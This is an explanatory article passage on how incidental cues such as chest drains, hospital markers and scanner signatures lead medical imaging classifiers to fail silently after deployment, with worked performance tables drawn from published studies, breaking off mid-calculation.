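# Incidental cues that silently change how medical imaging AI behaves after deployment

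## Imaging models, incidental cues and planted triggers: the basic ideas

Medical imaging AI is software that takes a scan, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a given disease. Developers build it by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit thousands of past images with recorded diagnoses. One much-studied model scores X-rays for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined its errors in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. They found that the model did well when the X-ray showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out, and poorly when there was no drain. A drain means that somebody has already found and treated the problem, so the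 model did poorly on the untreated patients, who are the ones in danger.

The drain is an incidental cue, which is a feature of an image that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the disease. A hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray, surgical ink on the skin, or the noise pattern of a particular scanner can also be an incidental cue. A cue failure is an error that occurs because the cue is absent, present for another reason, or altered.

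### Training, testing and scoring a classifier

The pneumothorax model is a classifier and, like nearly all current ones, a neural network. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on images labeled "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax". In the large public collections, these labels often come from software that searched the radiologists' written reports. During training, the network computes a score for an image, a formula measures the gap between the score and the label, and the training procedure adjusts each weight slightly to narrow the gap. After many rounds, the developers freeze the weights.

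They then test the model on held-out images, which were not used in training. These usually come from a random split of the same collection, so they reflect the same scanners, patients and treatment practices. External validation, a test on data from hospitals that supplied none of the training data, is harder to pass and much less common. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies that adapted large pretrained models to medical images, and could confirm independent external validation in 24.5% of them.

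To turn a score into a decision, somebody sets a threshold above which the software flags the patient. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that the threshold should depend on the medical harm from each kind of mistake. In their example, a 10% threshold for an ovarian tumour model means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one.

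The usual performance measures can all be calculated from one small table. This one covers 1,000 invented patients, 100 of whom have a pneumothorax, and a model that gives each patient one of three scores.

| Score | Patients | With pneumothorax | Without pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90 | 72 | 18 |
| 0.10 | 210 | 21 | 189 |
| 0.01 | 700 | 7 | 693 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the model flags the 90 patients in the top row. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients that it flags, here 72 of 100, or 72%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, 882 of 900, or 98%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, 72 of 90, or 80%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.05, the model flags 300 patients. Sensitivity rises to 93%, while specificity falls to 77% and positive predictive value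 falls to 31%.

AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The invented model has an AUC of 0.92. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients who score 0.10 have the disease, and likewise at every other score. The invented model is perfectly calibrated (72 of 90, 21 of 210, 7 of 700). A model can have a high AUC and poor calibration. If a developer divided every score by 100, the AUC would stay at 0.92 because the ranking of patients would be the same, but the scores would be useless as probabilities. Real models can have a milder form of this problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, built a pneumothorax classifier on MedCLIP, a network pretrained on medical images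 and text. It had a respectable AUC of 0.839, but its scores were clearly overconfident.

### Cues, confounders and shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on systematically different data. In medical imaging, a shortcut is a learned rule that relies on an incidental cue.

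In a toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes. It could have sorted the training pictures by shape, position or even the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More test pictures with the same layout could not have shown which rule it had learned, and testing on a random split of one hospital's X-rays has the same limitation.

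People often call the cue itself a "confounder". In the stricter, causal sense, a confounder is a common cause of two things, which makes them occur together even though neither causes the other. Very ill patients, for example, tend to have their X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine, and they also have more lung disease. Severe illness is the confounder, and the "portable" marker on the image is the incidental cue. Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2023), in *"Shortcuts" Causing Bias in Radiology Artificial Intelligence*, list such markers and chest tubes among the features that models use in place of true pathology. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the terminology, recommends keeping "confounder" for the causal meaning.

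The chest drain is a good reason to follow that advice, because its main link to the disease does not need a common cause. Doctors use the drain to treat the disease. Inferring a disease from its treatment works as long as most of the diseased patients in the images have been treated. The inference fails for diseased patients who arrive untreated, and a statistician who had adjusted for every confounder could still miss the problem.

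### Detecting a cue and using it

A network may detect a cue without using it. The difference is easiest to see in the last step of the calculation. The earlier layers of a classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, called a representation; in DenseNet-121, a network common in chest X-ray research, the list has 1,024 entries. The last layer takes weighted sums of these entries:

z = Wh + b

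Here h is the representation, W holds the last layer's weights, b is a constant and z gives the raw scores, one for each disease. Recovering the cue from h shows that the network detects it, but the model uses the cue only if changing the cue changes z. A change δ in the representation leaves every score the same if Wδ = 0. With 1,024 entries feeding five independent scores, 1,019 dimensions of the representation have no effect on any score.

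Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered the representations in two public chest X-ray models in ways that left all 18 of each model's outputs the same to 13 decimal places. A statistical alarm on the representation still went off in all six trials. The intervention was artificial, but it shows that a model's representation can change detectably without changing its outputs.

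Researchers have often tested whether a model uses a cue by testing whether the cue can be detected in the model's representation. The standard method is to freeze a network trained on disease, fit a new last layer that predicts something else, such as the patient's race, and treat success as a sign that race affects the diagnosis. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) showed that race can also be detected in networks never trained on disease. A disease network gave AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 for race, compared with 0.77 to 0.79 for a network trained only on everyday photographs and 0.67 to 0.75 for one with random weights. A model can only use information that is present in its representation, but finding the information there is no evidence that the model uses it. Detection has also become close to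 universal. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), one current chest X-ray network yielded the patient's sex with an AUC of 1.00.

Intervening on the models gives better evidence. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) trained many models to find effusion (fluid around the lung) while varying how strongly each one encoded the patient's age. They trained some on biased data, in which age and effusion were correlated, and others on balanced data, in which they were unrelated. Among models from which age was equally recoverable, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of life in those trained on balanced data and 47% in those trained on biased data. Measuring how well a network detects age therefore could not have distinguished the two groups.

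### Fixed weights, changing images

Once a model's weights are frozen, it always gives the same image the same score. But a hospital sees the model's behaviour through its results on successive patients, and those results can change because the images change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A shift that grows over time is usually called drift.

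Suppose that 80 of the 100 invented patients with a pneumothorax have a drain, and that at a threshold of 0.5 the model finds 68 of those 80 but only 4 of the 20 without a drain. That gives the 72% sensitivity from before. If the same software is then used in an emergency department where the proportions are reversed, it finds 17 of the 20 patients with drains and 16 of the 80 without, and sensitivity falls to 33%.

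Some shifts reduce performance even when a model uses no shortcut. If only 10 patients in 1,000 have a pneumothorax, a model with the same 72% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a positive predictive value of about 27%, down from 80%, because most flags now come from healthy patients. Prevalence shifts can be very large. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 cases were malignant in one test collection, 27 of 103 in a second and 447 of 449 in a third. A fall in performance at a new hospital is therefore a reason to look for a cue failure, but investigators have to rule out other explanations before diagnosing one.

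In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured such a fall. They trained two networks on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, and ran them unchanged on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a different hospital system. For pneumothorax, one network's AUC fell from 0.914 to 0.836 and the other's from 0.935 to 0.810. The CheXpert test set had only 202 images, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Heat maps of the second network centred on the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident correct detections and in all 8 confident false alarms. The network seems to have learned a template for where a pneumothorax usually sat in the Stanford images, which may help explain the drop, though this evidence comes from only a few dozen images.

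### What makes a cue failure silent

A cue failure is silent when nothing in the software's ordinary output, or in the summary figures that a hospital follows, sets it apart from normal operation. Part of the reason is mechanical. Software reports an error when a file is corrupt or the image has the wrong format, and an X-ray without a drain is a perfectly valid file. The network will compute a lung score for any grid of pixels of the right size, a skull included. (Pedersen and colleagues came across an X-ray of a skull, annotated with lung diseases, in a public chest collection.)

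The score often gives no warning either. When Zhang and colleagues' two networks were wrong about pneumothorax at the second hospital system, their average confidence in the wrong answer was 0.83 and 0.79. Those figures don't prove that the networks used a shortcut, or even that they were badly calibrated. The invented model above is perfectly calibrated, and its average confidence in its 46 errors is 0.87, because most of them are patients with the disease whom it scored as very probably healthy. When a disease is rare, good and bad models alike can be expected to miss patients with high confidence, and a clinician who sees a single low score cannot tell whether the model is good or bad. Confidence is still useful across many cases. Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma Fail*, used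 CT scans from outside hospitals to test three models that outline liver tumours. All three were poorly calibrated, but lower confidence did go with worse outlines, so a hospital could send the low-confidence cases to a radiologist.

Suppose the invented model got worse and missed all 20 of the untreated patients, where before it had found 4. Overall sensitivity would fall only from 72% to 68%, a change that chance alone often produces in a sample of 100 diseased patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a good average conceals poor performance on an unlabelled subset of cases.

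A model's average performance can also stay steady while its patients change. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) followed a chest X-ray classifier at a three-site hospital system in Ontario through the arrival of COVID-19. A statistical comparison of the images and outputs detected the change after a delay, but the AUC averaged over 14 findings barely changed. The model may simply have coped with the new patients, so the steady AUC doesn't prove hidden harm, but it does show that a steady average is weak evidence that nothing has changed. When the researchers artificially altered the mix of patients, the averaged scores changed by less than 3%, and scores for single diseases were more sensitive.

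### Planted triggers

Computer security has a deliberate version of this problem, called a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by tampering with training, that changes a model's output when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. The idea goes back to *BadNets* (2017), which gave the example of a street-sign classifier that performed normally on the user's own test images but classified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a special sticker on it. An attacker can create such a rule by adding images with the trigger and a false label to the training set, so that the network learns to associate the two. Chest drains get into training data through ordinary medical care, without an attacker or false labels, but the result is similar. The model passes its tests, but its answer can depend on an object that is not the disease. A pattern that acts as a trigger though nobody planted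 it is called a "natural trigger". If natural and planted triggers are similar enough, security researchers' methods for finding backdoors might also find shortcuts.

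## How a model learns to use a cue instead of the disease

Training reduces a network's error on its training images, but it cannot distinguish signs of disease from anything else that predicts the label. In the best-known study of this problem, the cue is the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Knowing where an X-ray came from therefore reveals a lot about its likely label, even without looking at the lungs.

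### What the hospital is worth in odds

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a rate of 34.2% means odds of 0.342/0.658, or 0.52. Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease for somebody who knows both the cue and the lung findings:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of disease given the cue alone. The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the findings among patients with the disease divided by their frequency among patients without it. With D for the disease, c for the cue and f for the findings, the rule reads:

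P(D | c, f) / P(not D | c, f) = [P(D | c) / P(not D | c)] × [P(f | D) / P(f | not D)]

This version makes the simplifying assumption that X-ray findings are equally strong evidence of pneumonia at every hospital, though pneumonia may look different in very ill inpatients. Suppose an X-ray shows a hazy patch that is five times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it.

| | Mount Sinai | NIH |
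|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia rate | 34.2% | 1.2% |
| Prior odds | 0.520 | 0.0121 |
| Posterior odds (prior odds × 5) | 2.60 | 0.061 |
| Posterior probability | 72% | 6% |

The same patch gives a probability of 72% at Mount Sinai and 6% at NIH, because the prior odds differ by a factor of 43. With a threshold of 50%, a model that followed this rule would flag a Mount Sinai patient if the findings had a likelihood ratio above 1.9, but would flag an NIH patient only if the ratio was above 82.

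A network can do this calculation in its last layer. The raw score z of a yes-or-no classifier is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by 43 means adding 3.8 (the natural logarithm of 43) to z. The last layer already computes z as a weighted sum of the entries in the representation. If some combination of those entries tracks the hospital, suitable weights on it can add the 3.8 that separates Mount Sinai from the NIH.

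### Why training finds the cue

A shortcut starts with a correlation, which can arise without anyone making a mistake. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared four public chest X-ray collections and found pneumothorax in 9.25% of the images in CheXpert but only 0.31% of those in PadChest, a Spanish collection. Within either collection, the hospital an image came from is no help in predicting pneumothorax, but it becomes a predictor when a developer pools the two to get more data.

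The network must also be able to detect the cue, and it can very easily detect which hospital an X-ray came from. When Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH test images, 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones and 95.6% of the Indiana ones. Metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image had a strong influence, but the network did not need them. The researchers divided each image into 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty. When Compton and colleagues cropped X-rays to the central 8 by 8 pixels, a network could still tell which of four collections an image came from 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

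Training does not always select the most reliable predictor, because ease of detection also matters. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes predictivity, how reliably a feature indicates the label, from availability, how easily a network can extract the feature. The researchers generated images containing a coloured square and a coloured circle. The colour of the square indicated the correct label 90% of the time. When the circle was equally reliable but larger, ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. When the circle was four times as large as the square, this excess reliance persisted even if the circle was less reliable. In simpler simulated data, linear networks showed little of this bias, and the bias grew as the researchers added layers.

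By that standard, a faint patch in one lung is at a disadvantage against a signature that runs through most of the image, especially after developers shrink the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, as Zech and colleagues did. There is some support for this in medical images, where *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (Boland et al., 2024) found a correlation between a shortcut's visual complexity and how far a model relied on it. Availability and predictivity are also hard to separate in practice. In the experiments of *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a cue became more available as its correlation with the label rose.

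Using the cue lowers a model's training error. Most classifiers measure error with cross-entropy, which for each image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. In the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH images, 10.3% have a pneumonia label. A model that gave every image a pneumonia probability of 10.3% would have an average error of 0.33. A model that used only the hospital an image came from, and no information about the lungs, could give each image that hospital's pneumonia rate and have an average error of 0.22, a third lower.

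A network can keep relying on a cue even after it has learned the real signs of disease. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) describes a simulated example in which one feature indicated the label perfectly and a shortcut feature was only correlated with it. Standard training still produced a model that used the shortcut wherever it worked and memorised the exceptions. The final training error was around one billionth, but a model that fits its training data this way fails on new data.

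An experiment on real X-rays confirms that the correlation itself makes a model perform worse. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. They selected training images in which heart failure coincided perfectly with the patient's sex, then tested the model on patients in whom the two were unrelated. Its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on data without the skew. In two public collections, with pneumonia as the diagnosis, the same manipulation lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 and from 0.82 to 0.63. These results come from a perfect correlation, which is the most extreme case. Skewing the training data by whether patients had a pacemaker had no clear effect, though few of them had one.

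As in the example of the stars and moons, a test on images from the same source as the training images cannot reveal a shortcut. Developers also commonly stop training when performance stops improving on a third set of images, which usually comes from that source too. A model that relies on a shortcut can still do well on new images from the same source, unlike a model with ordinary overfitting, which does badly on any image it has not seen before.

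### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues measured how much testing a model on images from the same source as its training data can overstate its performance. They trained versions of DenseNet-121 on the NIH images, the Mount Sinai images or both, and kept a fifth of the patients at each of those sites for testing. They used the Indiana images only for testing. After outside review, Zech and colleagues added a trivial rule that ignored the image and ranked each patient by the pneumonia rate at that patient's hospital. The AUCs were as follows.

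| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both, pooled | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |
| Hospital rate only | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.861 | – |

The trivial rule gives only two possible scores, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Its sensitivity is 91.5%, the share of pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai, and its specificity is 79.9%, the share of images without pneumonia that came from the NIH. The average is about 0.86, consistent with the rule's AUC of 0.861.

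The model trained on both hospitals has the highest AUC in the table, 0.931, but it was hardly any better than the single-site models at telling diseased patients from healthy ones within one hospital, which is what a hospital would use it for. Among Mount Sinai patients its AUC was 0.805, compared with 0.802 for the model trained only there. Among NIH patients it was 0.733, compared with 0.750 for the model trained only on NIH data. The improvement came from comparing patients between hospitals, which no doctor has to do. In about 73% of the pairs that make up the pooled AUC, the diseased patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH, and the model must have ranked nearly all of those pairs correctly to reach 0.931.

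At Indiana the same model scored 0.815, significantly below its internal result of 0.931. The table supports the conclusion that the internal result was misleading, which is narrower than the usual conclusion that the model failed to generalize. The model's Indiana score was higher than that of either single-site model and about the same as its own score within Mount Sinai. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval for 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885.

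A second experiment isolates the effect of the cue. The researchers drew five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. In the table below, the "hospital alone" figures are calculated from the hospitals' pneumonia rates by the same averaging as before, and the other AUCs are the researchers' results.

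| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Model, internal test | Model, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the internal and Indiana results were practically the same. When the rates were unequal, the internal AUC rose and the Indiana AUC fell, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. The gap between the internal and external results was statistically significant in all four skewed cohorts. The fall at Indiana is less certain, because the confidence intervals are wide and overlap (0.552 to 0.730 in the first row, 0.645 to 0.819 in the balanced row). Still, a developer choosing among these five models by internal AUC would have picked the one with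 the lowest AUC at Indiana.

### Hip fractures and the scanner

The problem also occurs within a single hospital system. For *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 Mount Sinai patients, about 3% of them with a fracture. They fitted models to predict 20 things from the image: fracture, five patient traits (sex, age, body mass index, pain and a recent fall) and 14 features of the hospital process, such as the department, the scanner and the waiting time. The models could predict all 20 to some degree. The AUC was 1.00 for the make of scanner model used, 0.79 for whether the doctor had ordered the X-ray as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture.

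The hospital-process variables predicted fracture better than the X-ray image did. The variables available when the X-ray was taken gave an AUC of 0.89 without the image, and adding the image did not improve it. This makes sense medically because staff quickly send patients with suspected fractures to a particular department, which has its own scanner.

To find out what the image model relied on, the researchers kept the 207 test images with fractures and changed the comparison group. The AUC was 0.77 with randomly chosen images of unbroken hips, 0.76 when the comparison patients were matched on age and sex, and 0.67 when they were matched on all five patient traits. Matching on the hospital process as well lowered it to 0.52, with a confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.58, which made the model indistinguishable from guessing. In a preprint of the study by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018),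 sensitivity at a threshold of 0.033 was 74% in both the full test set and the fully matched one, but specificity fell from 74% to 37%. The model was flagging most patients whose circumstances resembled those of a fracture patient, whether or not they had a fracture.

The design made this outcome more likely. The researchers shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels, ran them through a network trained on everyday photographs and kept only the ten summary numbers that captured the most variation between images. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten. A fine crack in a bone was unlikely to show up in those ten numbers, and the model had only 572 fracture images to learn from.

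The same test gave a different result on an Australian hip fracture model by Gale and colleagues, which had an AUC of 0.99 on both randomly chosen and fully matched patients. Its developers had trained a network to crop the image to the hip joint, kept that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and used about twice as many training images as Badgeley and colleagues, 12% of them with fractures. Badgeley and colleagues had fewer variables to match on in the Australian data, so the comparison is not exact, but it is good evidence that a model can learn the disease when the disease is visible enough in its input.

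### Knees, beer and refried beans

An X-ray should contain almost no direct evidence for some labels, so a model that predicts them successfully must rely on something else. In 2024 Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large NIH-funded research collection. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer—they don't* describes how the models "predicted" which patients avoided beer or refried beans. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an independent commentary, describes the accuracy for refried beans as "moderate".

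Under the odds rule, a knee joint's likelihood ratio for eating beans should be close to 1, so seeing the joint should barely change the prior odds. The researchers pointed to differences in X-ray equipment and to the markers of individual clinics. If diets differ between clinic locations, a model that recognises the clinic will predict bean eating better than chance. Beer is a slightly weaker example than beans because drinking habits vary with sex and body weight, which may both affect how a knee looks.

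The models could also learn the year an X-ray was taken. Attempts to remove the cues had only marginal success, because a model that could no longer use one cue would use another that it had not used before. Such cues can lead to false research findings as well as wrong diagnoses. A scientist could wrongly conclude that knees reveal diet because the model performed well on a held-out test set.

### When a cue carries legitimate information

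Some reliance on these cues may be justified. Doctors consider how common a disease is among their patients, as Bayes' rule requires. Hermann and colleagues allow for this by defining shortcut bias as reliance on a feature beyond that of an optimal classifier. Jabbour and colleagues note that older adults have a higher risk of pneumonia in general, so a model that detects age may do better across many hospitals.

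At a hospital that supplied training data, the objection is largely right about the probabilities. If 1.2% of NIH patients have pneumonia and the findings have a likelihood ratio of 5, then 6% is the correct answer, and a model that gave 72% would raise many false alarms. But all NIH patients share the hospital cue, so its contribution is constant and cannot help tell them apart. The staff already know which hospital they work in, and could supply the local rate as an explicit number and revise it when it changed, which they cannot do with a constant stored in the model's weights.

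Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate of 34.2% partly reflects how sick its patients were, since most of the X-rays came from portable machines on the wards. It also reflects how the X-rays were labelled. The software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present whenever the radiologist raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two sites. A model that learns Mount Sinai's rate is therefore partly learning how its radiologists word their reports, as well as how common pneumonia was there.

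Cues that vary within a hospital are more useful, because they can help to rank its patients by risk. Among patients with portable X-rays at Mount Sinai, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those in the emergency department, so the odds of pneumonia were 1.4 times as high on the wards. A network could distinguish the two groups in every test image. The researchers discovered why only when they inspected the images by hand. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. These differences do carry information about a patient's risk, but that information depends on which department uses which scanner.

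Badgeley and colleagues argue that patient and process variables can help a model that works alone, but that a model advising a doctor may lead the doctor to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 3% of patients in a group have a fracture. For one of these patients, a priority order triples the odds of a fracture and the findings on the image multiply them by 5, so the correct probability is 32%. If the model has already picked up the priority order from the scanner's signature, and the doctor triples the odds again after reading the order, the result is 58%.

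Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient and process variables as if they were independent. The AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that handled all the data together. When they used only the patient traits, it was 0.84 compared with 0.86. Ranking was only slightly worse, but AUC is a poor measure of the problem because double counting mainly exaggerates the probabilities.

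A correct prior also harms some patients more than others. Compton and colleagues trained models on X-rays from one hospital and then from two, and tested both versions on the same images from both hospitals. They divided the patients into four groups, the diseased and the healthy at each hospital, and looked at accuracy in the worst group. In 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), adding the second hospital lowered the worst group's accuracy, even though the new data came from a hospital in the test. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose for patients who would have been classified correctly by a guess based on their hospital and fell for the others. This is consistent with the odds rule, since a sick patient at the low-rate hospital needs far stronger findings to cross the threshold. A hospital that aims to find those patients may therefore find a policy unacceptable even if it is right on average.

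The defence fails at a hospital outside the training data, because the cue has no established link to the disease rate there. Suppose an Indiana X-ray resembles the Mount Sinai images in its processing. A model that relies on the hospital cue will give a probability of 72% for findings that warrant about 5% at Indiana's rate of 1.0%. If every Indiana image resembled the Mount Sinai images equally, all the odds would be wrong by the same factor and the AUC would not change, so an external test that reports only the AUC can miss this error. If the resemblance varies, a healthy patient whose X-ray looks like Mount Sinai's can rank above a sick patient whose X-ray does not.

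A correlation that holds at every hospital can still be a poor basis for diagnosis. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a higher risk of pneumonia to any X-ray from a portable scanner. The model might pass an external test because that link holds nearly everywhere, but the doctor who ordered the portable X-ray already knows that the patient is too ill to move. Current models also infer one disease from another. In *RoentMod*, researchers used an image generator to add a single disease to X-rays that had no findings, and existing chest X-ray models raised their scores for other diseases too. Part of that rise may be justified because diseases occur together, but a rise caused by a treatment, such as a chest drain, is harder to justify.

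## Chest drains, skin ink and text markers: cues visible in the image

A chest drain, a purple ring of ink or a letter in the corner of an X-ray is easy to see, unlike the hospital-specific patterns that can extend across a whole X-ray unnoticed. Researchers can therefore sort images by whether they contain the visible cue, or add and remove it, and observe what happens to the model's score.

### Chest drains

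Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the drain effect in a public copy of CheXNet, a well-known research model, trained on the NIH chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was present, and found a drain in 80% of them. The model's AUC was 0.87 for all cases, 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

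These figures are not quite consistent. If the researchers compared both groups with the same patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be the weighted average of 0.94 and 0.77. That average is 0.91 if 80% of the pneumothorax patients had drains, and 0.87 if about 60% did. Pedersen and colleagues, using labels from non-experts, count drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images (63%) in the collection's standard test set, though the two teams may not have used the same images. By either count, most of the pneumothorax cases used to calculate the overall AUC were treated patients.

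Positive predictive value also differed, at 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without, though part of that gap probably reflects how common the disease was in each group.

Drains are common in the data because hospitals X-ray patients repeatedly after inserting one. A patient with a pneumothorax may have a single X-ray before a doctor inserts the drain. Afterwards, staff take more to check the tube's position and see whether the lung has re-expanded, and radiologists keep mentioning the pneumothorax in their reports. Software that extracts labels from those reports will mark each of these images as positive, so one treated patient can contribute many positive images, compared with only one or two from an untreated patient.

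The drain is also very easy for a network to detect, whereas a pneumothorax may show only as a thin line near the edge of the lung. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), an AI coding agent built a drain detector that trained for 30 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The detector found every drain in its test set and had an overall accuracy of 97.1%.

Untreated patients are the ones in danger, so they need a diagnosis urgently. Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, measured an average wait of an hour and a half at a Munich university hospital before a radiologist reported on an X-ray with a pneumothorax, although an experienced radiologist can read one in a minute or two. A hospital could use AI to move urgent images to the front of that queue, but a model that relied on drains would put treated patients ahead of untreated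 ones.

The opposite error, a false alarm, affects patients who have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung or recent surgery, and those whose lung has already re-expanded. *Impact of AI Assistance in Pneumothorax Detection on Chest Radiographs* lists chest tubes, skin folds and rib edges among the common sources of false pneumothorax alarms. These patients are usually under close observation, so a false alarm is likely to harm them less than a missed pneumothorax harms an untreated patient.

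### Whether the drain or the disease explains the gap

The effect appears in more than one model and collection. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on CheXpert, the Stanford collection, and tested them on both CheXpert and NIH images. Two data science students labelled the drains in CheXpert. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 with neither a pneumothorax nor a drain, and the researchers varied only whether the pneumothorax images contained drains. With 24,000 training images, the AUC on CheXpert was 0.81 when half of the pneumothorax images contained drains.

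| Training images | CheXpert, with drain | CheXpert, without | NIH, with drain | NIH, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.802 | 0.698 | 0.753 | 0.582 |
| 8,000 | 0.831 | 0.722 | 0.768 | 0.633 |
| 16,000 | 0.848 | 0.758 | 0.768 | 0.644 |
| 24,000 | 0.847 | 0.767 | 0.811 | 0.655 |

More data improved the networks' performance in both groups but narrowed the gap only slightly, from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on the NIH images.

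A gap like this doesn't prove that a network uses the drain. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, so the cases without drains might simply be harder to see. Data from Munich make it unlikely that this explains the whole gap. Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, ran CheXNet on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs, 1,476 of whom had a pneumothorax on one side. The cases without drains were not noticeably smaller. The distance between lung and chest wall was under 1 cm in 43% of them, compared with 41% of the cases with drains.

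The researchers then compared patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain with patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. CheXNet's AUC was 0.59 for pneumothoraces under 1 cm, 0.48 for those of 1 to 2 cm and 0.55 for those over 2 cm. Even for the largest ones, its performance was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. When the patients with a pneumothorax had the drains instead, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. This suggests that size alone did not explain the original gap, because the model could no longer detect even large pneumothoraces when the comparison patients had the drains.

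### The same model in an emergency department

Suppose, in another invented example, that a model finds 90% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 55% of those without. If p is the share of cases with a drain, then:

overall sensitivity = 0.90p + 0.55(1 − p) = 0.55 + 0.35p

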